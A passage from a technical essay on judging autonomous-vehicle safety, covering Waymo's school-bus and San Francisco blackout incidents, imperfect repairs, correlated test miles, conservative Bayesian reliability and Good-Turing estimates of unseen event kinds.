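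By Waymo's account, an update created a new fault in a common situation. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any before the August release must have had another cause.

The correction did not end the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) puts the district's count at 24 by mid-January. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reports at least four incidents since the update and quotes Waymo's claim of "material improvement". At the autumn's pace, the five or so school weeks between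 the two counts would have brought roughly seven to ten incidents, so the five added to the count are only weak evidence of improvement.

The Austin district also tried to help. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the district met Waymo in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". As evidence that retraining can fail, Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED story, which reported that the district's attempt to help train the cars hadn't worked.

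However, at least one of the later incidents, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, but its software couldn't determine with enough confidence whether the bus's signals were active, so it asked a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

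"Passing a stopped school bus" is thus one kind of event with several causes. The November correction may have removed the fault that Waymo described and left others in place. The residual-rate formula requires each kind to be narrow enough for one repair to remove all of it. An analyst who defines kinds by what the car did wrong may mistake a successful repair for a failed one, and will underestimate how many repairs remain.

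On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after the correction, but the incident rate may still have fallen, because the period after the correction may be much longer than the period before it, and the fleet has grown. If 60 percent of the incidents came afterwards, over a period five times as long, the weekly rate would have fallen by 70 percent, which would make the correction useful but imperfect. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

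### What imperfect repairs cost

Repairs that sometimes fail are easy to add to the formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, successful repairs of kind j arrive at rate sλ(j), and the expected failure rate after the test becomes

Σ λ(j) × e^(−sλ(j)T).

Failed repairs matter most where testing seemed to work best. If half of all repairs fail, Koopman's first system ends its billion miles with one failure per 148 million miles instead of one per 22 billion. So a system with only a few, fairly common kinds of failure can still be much less safe than its test record suggests. Failed repairs make almost no difference to the second system, because even successful repairs barely lowered its failure rate.

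Repairs that introduce new faults are more dangerous to the second system, where each successful repair removes a failure that would have happened once in 100 billion miles. If one repair in 100 introduces a fault that causes a failure once in a billion miles, it cancels the benefit of the other 99. Another half a billion miles of testing would probably not reveal that fault.

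## What happens when failures are correlated or conditions change?

The calculations so far mostly treat each mile as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. In real fleets, failures can be correlated and conditions can change. If the seven Waymo cars that entered a closed lane on 18 May 2026 all met the same cones, they are closer to one observation than to seven. After an update, a change of season or a move to another city, the miles already driven no longer come from the same distribution as the miles ahead.

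### How much is a clustered mile worth?

Failures can come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a car to make several mistakes in a row. An error can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely.

Observations made seconds apart can be dependent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that repeatedly allows or overrules the car's planned movement, and they count each decision as one observation. In their invented log, six successive decisions, including one false alarm and one missed danger, seem to concern a single object as its distance shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. Such decisions are hardly independent,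 and Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is only an approximation here.

A standard formula shows how much such dependence can cost. Suppose a fleet's miles fall into clusters of m miles, such as all the miles it drives in one district in one hour, and different clusters are independent. Each mile scores 1 if it brings a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of this score and ρ the correlation between any two miles in the same cluster. The number of failures in a cluster then has variance

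mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the miles were independent, only the first term, mσ², would remain. Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the total mileage by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent miles that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate.

If test miles fall into clusters of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.01 within each cluster, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99. A test of 100 million miles then provides as much information as about 9.1 million independent miles.

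A correlation of 0.01 between miles in a cluster is large when failures are rare. If one mile has a failure, every other mile in the cluster has about a 1 percent chance of having one too. For a car that normally fails once in 100 million miles, that is a million times the usual risk.

The design effect describes the variance of a count, so it gives only an approximate limit for a test without failures. Applying the rule of three to 9.1 million miles gives an upper limit of 33 failures per 100 million miles, which is about right if every cluster with any failures has eleven. But the correlation would also be 0.01 if nearly all of those clusters had a single failure and about one in 100,000 had a failure in every mile. The limit would then be 3.03 per 100 million miles, compared with 3.00 for independent miles. A test without failures can't show which limit applies or provide an estimate of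 ρ, because there are no failures to correlate. The estimate has to come from other data, such as less serious incidents.

When one cause affects a whole city at once, we learn very little from the mileage. A fleet that drives 200 million miles and meets one city-wide power cut has provided one observation of power cuts, whether 100 or 1,000 of its cars were on the road. Suppose the fleet gets through it without blocking the streets. If its chance of blocking them in such a power cut is f, its chance of getting through this one was 1 − f, so at 95 percent confidence we can rule out only values of f above 95 percent. Showing that f is below 10 percent would take 29 power cuts without trouble, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At one power cut per 200 million miles, that is 5.8 billion miles.

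### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals and mobile phone networks also failed, and Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Videos showed some of the robotaxis stopping at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

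According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat an intersection with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked well in smaller outages.

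A support centre that is normally more than adequate can be overwhelmed when a single event makes many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average ten cars need help at once, and the chance that more than 25 do is less than one in 50,000, so a staff of 25, each helping one car at a time, would almost always be enough. But if a power cut makes a tenth of the cars ask for help at the same time, the centre gets 100 requests and 75 of those cars must wait.

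Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It had cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Rides resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

Waymo has not disclosed how many cars stopped. During the peak of the outage, its fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car then drove on by itself in more than 96 percent of these cases, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city and one car can stop several times. When officials asked in January how many vehicles had stalled, a Waymo representative declined to say, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers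 and blackout timeline* (2026).

SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals of Waymo cars, at least two of them by the city's emergency crews. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, but it would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

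The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state, told Reuters that it was "looking into specifics". Republic World (2025) reports that the commission did not say exactly what it was examining. Koopman told Newsday that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

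A single dark traffic light was a familiar kind of event for Waymo. The failure-rate sum assigns it one failure fraction, but that evening the chance that a car got stuck depended on how many others were requesting help. The 7,000 crossings were therefore not independent tests, and success in small outages was weak evidence about a large one. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This may well help, but only another large power cut can test it under the same conditions.

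### Assessing a system without assuming independence

Calculating the design effect requires a value for the correlation, but an assessor may have only a vague suspicion that the tests are correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include that suspicion in a reliability assessment. It uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes the least favourable prior consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can justify.

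Salako and Zhao replace independence with a model that has two unknowns. One is x, the probability that a test fails. The other is y, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If x stays the same throughout the test, the chance of a failure straight after a success must be (1 − y)x/(1 − x), and the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − y)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When y equals x, this becomes (1 − x)ⁿ, the usual formula for independent tests. When y is larger than x, failures cluster, and so do successes. If y = 1, the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however many tests are run, because a system that passes the first test passes all the others.

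The assessor supplies a prior distribution for x and the probabilities that successive results are positively or negatively correlated. The theorem gives the lowest confidence that any joint prior with these properties can produce after n tests without failure. That confidence is 1/(1 + Q), where Q is the probability that the system misses the reliability requirement but passes all n tests, divided by the probability that it meets the requirement and passes them all, both calculated under the worst prior. This prior gives perfect positive correlation to some systems that miss the requirement, which makes them as likely as possible to pass every test. It gives the strongest negative correlation to some systems that meet the requirement, which makes them as unlikely as possible to do so.

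In the examples, three assessors want a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. Before testing, they are 60, 63 and 83 percent confident that the system meets this requirement, and each gives positive and negative correlation a 5 percent chance. As failure-free tests accumulate, their confidence at first grows almost as it would if the tests were independent, but then it peaks and falls towards zero.

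A simpler example from Salako and Zhao makes the reason easier to see. The requirement is the same, but the assessor holds only one belief about the failure probability: a 75 percent chance that it is no more than one in 100,000. If we add a 5 percent chance of positive correlation and rule out negative correlation, the lowest confidence after n clean tests is

0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.20 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.05 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)].

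The three terms in the denominator stand for a reliable system, an unreliable system with independent failures, and an unreliable system with perfectly correlated results.

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

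Repeated tests without a failure soon rule out the unreliable system with independent failures, but they can't rule out the one with perfectly correlated results. After a million tests, a record with no failures is unlikely even for the reliable system, which should have failed about ten times.

The bottom row shows a worst case, in which the reliable system is never better than one failure in 100,000 tests. It is not the probability that a real system is safe. If the 75 percent belief were that the software has no faults, confidence would level off at about 94 percent instead of collapsing. Salako and Zhao consider this possibility for simple nuclear protection systems, but not for cars that depend on imperfect machine learning.

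Perfect correlation is also an extreme assumption. In practice, it means that something other than good software explains the clean record, such as tests that were all easy or a detection method that missed failures. More of the same testing can't rule out these explanations, so the assessor has to check the choice of tests and the detection method directly.

Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can have a large effect. In another example from Salako and Zhao, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99 percent upper limit on its failure probability is about one in 21,000. A prior probability of 0.35 percent that the tests are positively correlated raises that limit to one in ten.

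A few failures during testing can help an assessor become confident that a car is reliable enough. Salako and Zhao treat each mile as a trial that fails if there is a fatal event, and they require no more than one failure in 100 million miles. If the miles were perfectly correlated, the car would fail in all of them or in none, so a test with both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach 100 percent given enough further miles without failure, though it takes more miles if the failures were consecutive. The exception is an assessor who, before the test, believed in positive correlation at least as strongly as in the car's reliability. After isolated failures, this assessor's confidence can be as low as zero, however long the test continues.

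In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite these results as evidence that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Such departures don't always matter this much, and Salako and Zhao recommend checking case by case. Their model is better suited to these checks than to describing a fleet, because it links each test only to the one before, with the same strength throughout, whereas a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once for several hours.

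### What kind of change?

Even independent test miles can give a misleading estimate of the failure rate if they come from a different distribution than the miles the car will drive. The failure-rate sum helps to separate changes in how often each situation occurs, r(k), from changes in how often the car mishandles it, f(k).

A software update changes f(k). Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a failure, but the current version has driven only the last 5 million. The whole record would give an upper limit of 3 failures per 100 million miles. The current version's miles give a limit of 60 per 100 million, unless the assessor has reason to carry over some confidence from earlier versions. An update also creates correlation, because it can put the same new fault into every car within days.

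A new city changes r(k), and may also change f(k), for example if its road crews mark closed lanes differently. In California, a company must submit an amended application to the Department of Motor Vehicles and wait for approval before it expands to new areas (CPUC, 2026).

Seasons change r(k) in a cycle. If a car fails once per million miles for nine months of the year and four times per million in the three winter months, its rate over a year of even driving is 1.75 per million. A test that avoids winter would estimate the rate at 1 per million. Testing for a full year corrects the mix of seasons but samples only one winter, no matter how many cars drive through the same snowstorms.

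A new type of object adds its own failures to the car's total failure rate. Suppose a new type of delivery robot begins to appear 2,000 times per million miles and the car mishandles one encounter in 1,000. The robots then add two failures per million miles. The developer relies on monitoring the cars in service to discover these failures.

Zhao and colleagues say that the usual models can still be a useful approximation when the software or the environment changes. This seems reasonable when the changes are small compared with the uncertainty already in the estimate, but not for a change as large as a move to a city with four times as many roadworks.

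### Reweighting old data for a new city

If the same situations occur in the old and new cities at different frequencies, developers can correct for the difference by combining the old city's failure fractions with the new city's encounter rates. In this invented example, a fleet has driven 20 million miles in the old city, and three kinds of situation cause all its failures.

| Situation | Encounters per million miles, old city | Encounters per million miles, new city | Failures in the old city | Failure fraction |
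|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flooded roads | 200 | 50 | 8 | 1 in 500 |
| Ordinary junctions | 500,000 | 600,000 | 10 | 1 in a million |

The fleet had 38 failures in 20 million miles, or 1.9 per million. In the new city, closed lanes should cause 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 failures per million miles, floods 0.1 and junctions 0.6. The expected total is 4.7 per million, about two and a half times the old rate.

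We get the same answer if we weight each old failure by its situation's encounter rate in the new city divided by the rate in the old one. A failure in a closed lane has a weight of 4, one on a flooded road 0.25, and one at a junction 1.2. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on the 20 failures in closed lanes. If failures are independent, the standard error is about 0.9 per million miles, and the 38 failures give about the same precision as 26 equally weighted ones.

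Reweighting also works when the record contains no failures. If no situation is more than W times as frequent in the new city as in the old one, the new failure rate can't be more than W times the old rate, because no term in the sum grows by more than that factor. Twenty million miles without a failure would give an upper limit of 0.15 failures per million miles in the old city. Here W is 4, so the limit for the new city is 0.6 per million miles.

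This method fails for situations that the old data don't contain. Suppose the new city has snow, which the car will meet 300 times per million miles, and the old city had none. The total rises from 4.7 failures per million miles to 5.0 if the car mishandles one snowy encounter in 1,000, and to 19.7 if it mishandles one in 20. The old log fits both values equally well. The weight for snow would be 300 divided by zero, so W is infinite and the method gives no upper limit.

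A few encounters in the old city hardly limit the possible failure rate in the new one. If the car met two trams in the old city and handled both correctly, it could still fail in up to 77.6 percent of tram encounters, at 95 percent confidence. If it meets 1,000 trams per million miles in the new city, that is up to 776 failures per million miles.

Developers also have to decide how finely to divide the situations. Reweighting assumes that each group's failure fraction is the same in both cities, which is more plausible for "lane closed by cones at night in rain" than for "closed lane". But narrower groups contain fewer encounters from the old city, and more of them contain none. If the distribution of kinds is heavy-tailed, many groups will be empty however long the fleet has driven there. Estimating the total probability of those empty groups is a separate problem, and dependent encounters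 make it harder.

Correlation between failures also makes the estimate less precise for situations that the old data contain. Suppose the 20 failures in closed lanes came from two badly marked sites, ten at each. The estimate for the new city is still 4.7 failures per million miles, but its standard error rises from 0.9 to about 2.8, because the largest part of the estimate now depends on only two independent observations.

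## Can the probability of an unseen kind of event be estimated?

A fleet's log contains evidence about the total probability of the kinds of event the fleet has not yet encountered. The most useful entries are singletons, the kinds that appear exactly once. If a log has many singletons, the fleet has probably missed many other kinds that are about as rare.

Alan Turing had this idea while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, part of each key was a three-letter sequence that operators picked from a book. They tended to reuse sequences, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to have been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

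### From singletons to the missing mass

Suppose again that encounters are i.i.d. and that each is of kind j with probability p(j). Kind j appears exactly once in n encounters with probability n × p(j) × (1 − p(j))ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n encounters could be the one. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, E[K₁(n)]. Dividing by n gives

E[K₁(n)]/n = Σ p(j) × (1 − p(j))ⁿ⁻¹ = M(n − 1).

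The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters. The Good-Turing estimator, K₁/n, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the missing mass for a log one encounter shorter, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Schapire show that the one-encounter difference changes the expected missing mass by at most 1/n.

We can derive the same formula by removing one encounter from the log and checking whether its kind appears among the other n − 1. If it doesn't, the encounter would have been new to a fleet with only those others on record. Repeating the check for every encounter gives K₁ new kinds in n trials, a fraction of K₁/n.

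If a log of 10,000 encounters contains 138 kinds, 69 of which appear once, the estimate is 69/10,000, or 0.69 percent, so about one encounter in 145 should be of a new kind. These are the average counts for the 1/j² model, and the estimate matches that model's missing mass, but the analyst can calculate the estimate without knowing the model.

Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error. If K₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice, the mean squared error is approximately

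(K₁ + 2K₂ − K₁²/n)/n²,

with each count replaced by its expected value. In the example K₂ is about 17, so the typical error is 0.10 percentage points, or 15 percent of the estimate.

The typical error after 10,000 encounters is largest, at 0.78 percentage points, when there are about 11,700 equally common kinds. That distribution would produce about 4,260 singletons, so it can't plausibly have produced a log with 69. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that even the best possible estimator could reduce this worst-case error by little more than a third.

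### The effect of labels

Suppose 900 of the 10,000 entries are labeled "person in the road", and the analyst replaces that label with finer ones that record what the person was doing. If 30 of the new labels appear just once, the log now has 99 singletons and the estimate rises to 0.99 percent. A safety argument that uses either estimate must therefore include the analyst's definition of the kinds.

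The analyst should choose the classification before looking at the log, to avoid the temptation to file odd encounters under familiar headings. Moving 35 of the 69 singletons into the familiar kinds they most resemble would roughly halve the estimate, even though the roads would be no more predictable.

Labelling mistakes also matter, because the estimate depends on so few entries. If annotators accidentally give 0.5 percent of the entries a unique label, they add about 50 singletons, and the estimate rises from 0.69 to 1.19 percent. Perception software can make the opposite mistake by logging a new kind of object under a familiar label.

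### How high could the missing mass be?

McAllester and Schapire also derive an upper limit that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ K₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

The constants come from three sources of chance variation, each allotted a third of the permitted error δ. Unseen kinds with probabilities above 1/n contribute √3. Rarer unseen kinds and the number of singletons contribute √2 each.

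At 95 percent confidence, the second term is 4.56 × 0.0202, or 9.2 percentage points, for the example log. The upper limit is therefore 9.9 percent, about 14 times the estimate. A longer log may not reduce this ratio, because the second term and the missing mass in the 1/j² model both shrink as 1/√n. The limit would still be about 14 times the estimate after a million encounters.

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) gives a tighter limit that also uses the number of different kinds in the log. Both limits appear below for the average counts of the 1/j² model.

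| | After 10,000 encounters | After a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | 0.69% | 0.069% |
| 95% upper limit, McAllester and Schapire | 9.9% | 0.99% |
| 95% upper limit, Favaro and Naulet | 3.6% | 0.13% |

An analyst can get a tighter interval by assuming that the error roughly follows a bell curve. After 10,000 encounters, the 95 percent interval is then about 0.5 to 0.9 percent. The approximation is reasonable with 69 singletons but not with two or three. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) uses simulations to compare several such intervals and suggests how to choose one for a given sample.

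The same total could come from one fairly common unseen kind or from thousands of very rare ones. But we can put an upper limit on how common any single unseen kind is. A kind with probability p is absent from n encounters with probability about e^(−np), and at most 1/p kinds can have probability p or more. The chance that the log has missed any of them is therefore at most e^(−np)/p. For 10,000 encounters, this bound falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so we can be 95 percent confident that every unseen kind makes up less than about one encounter in 1,000, however many unseen kinds there are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives intervals that likewise don't grow with the number of kinds, and shows that they are almost as narrow as possible.

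### Why no estimator works for every distribution

These limits concern the absolute error, which can be misleading when the missing mass is small. If the true value is 0.0001 percent and the estimate is 0.01 percent, the absolute error is less than 0.01 percentage points, but the estimate is a hundred times too high. Favaro and Naulet point out that even an estimator that always returns zero has a small absolute error after a long enough log.

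Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator of the total probability of unseen kinds of event achieves a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. For any estimator, there is a distribution for which the relative error exceeds a fixed threshold, with at least a fixed probability, at infinitely many lengths of the log.

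The proof uses a distribution that falls in steps, each half as probable as the last. Each step after the first contains two kinds of event, one with a quarter of the step's probability and the other with three quarters. The estimator has no information about which is which.

The step with probability 1/2,048 contains two kinds, and all the rarer steps together also have probability 1/2,048. Suppose a log of 6,656 encounters contains every more common kind and the first of these two, but not the second or anything rarer. If the second kind has three quarters of its step's probability, the missing mass is 1.75/2,048, or 0.085 percent. If it has one quarter, the missing mass is 1.25/2,048, or 0.061 percent.

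Both arrangements can produce the same log, so an estimator must return the same estimate for both, and no estimate is close to both values. Mossel and Ohannessian show that such logs occur with a probability of at least one in 5,000 at every step. At each step in turn, they choose an arrangement that the estimator gets wrong. Together, these choices form a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing as the log grows.

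The two values differ by a factor of only 1.4, which would rarely change a safety decision. More worryingly, Favaro and Naulet prove that for any estimator using logs of a fixed length, there is a distribution for which its relative error almost certainly exceeds, say, 99 percent.

Suppose, for example, that all 10,000 encounters in a log are of the same kind. If the missing mass is one in a million, the chance of getting such a log is 99 percent, and if it is one in a billion, the chance is even higher. The log is consistent with both values, so any estimate based on it must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

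Ayed and colleagues prove Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem more simply by drawing the distribution at random from a Dirichlet process, a family whose probabilities fall roughly geometrically. For one standard member of this family, the missing mass after 10,000 encounters averages 0.01 percent, but it has a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.0005 and 0.03 percent. The kinds in the log do not narrow this range. A longer log lowers both ends but leaves the ratio between them at nearly 60.

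### Why a heavy tail makes novelty easier to measure

The Good-Turing estimator works poorly with light tails because they produce too few singletons. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result by Ben-Hamou and colleagues that the estimator's relative error shrinks towards zero whenever the expected number of singletons grows without limit. Under a power law, that number grows in proportion to n^α. If each kind is half as common as the last, it stays at about 1.4 however long the log is. About one log in five then has no singletons, so the estimate is zero.

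The next table compares the typical relative error for the three distributions used earlier.

| Distribution | After 10,000 encounters | After a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| p(j) proportional to 1/j² | 15% | 5% |
| Each kind 1% rarer than the last | 14% | 14% |
| Each kind half as common as the last | 118% | 118% |

The relative error of a count of N singletons is roughly proportional to 1/√N. Since N grows as n^α, the relative error falls as n^(−α/2). Ayed and colleagues prove that Good-Turing achieves this rate for power laws and that no estimator can achieve a faster rate for all of them. With a hundred times as much data, the relative error falls by a factor of about 8 if α is 0.9, but only about 1.6 if α is 0.2.

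The tail that makes repair so slow therefore makes novelty easy to measure.

Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that heavy tails are both necessary and sufficient for estimating the probabilities of rare events, but "necessary" seems too strong. The middle row of the table has a light tail, and its error of 14 percent is still good enough for most purposes. Mossel and Ohannessian themselves show that if the distribution is known to be geometric, an analyst can estimate its ratio and calculate the missing mass from that. But their method requires knowing how the kinds rank from most to least common, which nobody knows for road events.

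Favaro and Naulet show that a heavy tail, as usually defined, is not sufficient to guarantee a reliable estimate from a log of a given length. The definition describes only the distant end of the distribution, so a distribution that meets it could look light-tailed over the first trillion encounters and follow a power law only after that. They recover a guarantee by assuming more about how quickly the tail settles into its final shape. In practice, the number of singletons in the log is a better guide to whether the estimate is reliable than a general belief that driving has a heavy tail.

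### How many new kinds will more data bring?

Good and Toulmin extended the estimator in 1956 to predict the number of new kinds in a further stretch of data. Suppose the fleet has logged n encounters and will log another t × n. A kind with probability p is absent from the first log with probability of about e^(−np) and then appears in the second with probability 1 − e^(−tnp). The expected number of new kinds is therefore

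Σ e^(−np) × [1 − e^(−tnp)] = Σ e^(−np) × [tnp − (tnp)²/2! + (tnp)³/3! − …], over all kinds.

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly r times in the first log is Kᵣ = Σ e^(−np) × (np)ʳ/r!, so the series becomes

new kinds = tK₁ − t²K₂ + t³K₃ − t⁴K₄ + …

For one more encounter, t is 1/n and the first term is the Good-Turing estimate.

Suppose that in the example log 69 kinds appear once, 17 twice, 9 three times, 5 four times, 4 five times and 3 six times. To predict how many new kinds will appear in the next 10,000 encounters, we set t = 1 and get 69 − 17 + 9 − 5 + 4 − 3 = 57. The remaining terms nearly cancel. For power laws, Ben-Hamou and colleagues instead estimate α as K₁/K, the share of kinds that appear once, which is 0.5 here. They then predict (2^α − 1)/α × K₁ new kinds, which is also 57.

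The Good-Toulmin series becomes unreliable when we predict further ahead. For the next 30,000 encounters, t is 3 and successive partial sums are 207, 54, 297, −108, 864 and −1,323, while the correct answer in the 1/j² model is 138. Each kind that appears ten times changes the total by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so chance variation in a few counts overwhelms the prediction. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that the estimator is unbiased at any range, but that its variance grows rapidly once the new sample is as large as the old one. For new samples up to that size, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that the estimator's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible.

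Damping the later terms extends the range. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu study such predictions in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) explains that their smoothed estimator works until the new sample is about log n times as large as the original sample of n observations, and that no method can go further for every distribution. For n = 10,000, the natural logarithm is about 9. The theorem sets the range only up to a constant factor, but making predictions for a record ten times as long is already ambitious.

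Analysts must assume a shape for the tail to predict the rate of novelty further ahead, even though the log may fit both an endless power law and one that stops at the thousandth kind of event. The Good-Turing estimate of the current rate is about right in either case, because its derivation doesn't depend on whether the number of kinds is finite. A developer can therefore estimate the current rate of novelty much more reliably than its future decline.

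### When one event fills many log entries

Everything so far assumes independent encounters. A car that drives past roadworks may log them every second, so a kind of event encountered only once can appear many times in the log. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 independent encounters from the 1/j² model and each fills exactly ten consecutive entries. The true missing mass is about 2.2 percent, but no kind appears exactly once in the 10,000 entries, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero.

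Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, study missing mass in Markov chains, where the next entry depends only on the current one. In their example, the chain repeats the current kind with probability 1 − p and otherwise picks a kind at random from a list much longer than the log. When p is at most 1/4, the true missing mass is at least 75 percent on average, while the average Good-Turing estimate is at most p. More data doesn't close this gap if the list stays much longer than the log.

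The solution, called WingIt, changes the removal test described earlier. It takes out an entry along with the entries around it, then checks whether the same kind appears in the rest of the log. In the roadworks example, about 22 kinds each come from a single encounter. With a window longer than ten entries, all 220 of their entries count as surprises, which gives the correct 2.2 percent.

The window has to be much longer than the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of entries after which the chain's state barely depends on where it started. Pananjady and colleagues prove that WingIt's mean squared error is then at most about the mixing time divided by the number of entries, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of kinds. No estimator can do much better in the worst case. With a mixing time of ten and 10,000 entries, this bound gives a typical error of about 3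 percentage points, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. That is too weak to confirm an estimate of 2.2 percent, although the actual error may be much smaller. WingIt also performed much better than Good-Turing in their simulations and on sequences made from natural text.

For a fleet, the window would have to cover all the cars that met the same roadworks, but the theory covers only a single sequence. Slow cycles are harder still, because if conditions depend on the season, the log must cover many years before the mixing time is small compared with its length. WingIt estimates the chance that an encounter at a random time is new. The chance that the next entry is new can be very different, because that entry probably shows the same roadworks again.

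### Software testing as a search for species

Software testers have used these methods for years. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see whether it crashes. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compares fuzzing to an ecologist's search for species. A species might be a piece of code that an input causes to run or a type of error. Each input is an observation, and the residual risk of a fuzzing campaign is the probability that the next input reveals a new species.

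Suppose a fuzzer has tried 100 million inputs without a crash, and 20 pieces of code were each reached by only one input. The estimated probability that the next input reaches new code is 20/100 million, or one in 5 million. At 1,000 inputs a second, that is about one new piece of code every 83 minutes, which helps a tester decide whether to continue. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the estimate to a longer campaign.

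An input can belong to several species at once, unlike an encounter in the model of kinds, so K₁/n estimates the expected number of new species from the next input. The probability of finding at least one can't be higher than this expected number, so K₁/n errs toward overestimating that probability.

Böhme reports that estimators based on species seen once or twice performed well, and that the estimate from one fuzzing campaign was fairly representative of others of the same length. These results are encouraging, but fuzzing is a favourable case because the computer records every input, applies the same definition of a species each time and can easily generate millions more inputs.

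A low discovery probability puts an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug only if every remaining bug would show up as a new species. If the species are pieces of code, a bug may remain in code that has already run a million times because only an unusual value triggers it, and finding that bug would not add a new species. For crashes, the rule of three gives a direct upper limit of 3 per 100 million inputs, which is lower than the estimated 20 per 100 million for new species. The species count is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue testing than for setting an upper limit on the crash rate.

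The estimate also applies only to the fuzzer's inputs, which may be very different from those in real use. Böhme adds that in search-based testing the choice of new inputs depends on the results of earlier ones, which violates the i.i.d. assumption. If a fuzzer gets better at reaching new code, an estimate of its future discoveries based on its past results will be too low.

### Blind-spot mass

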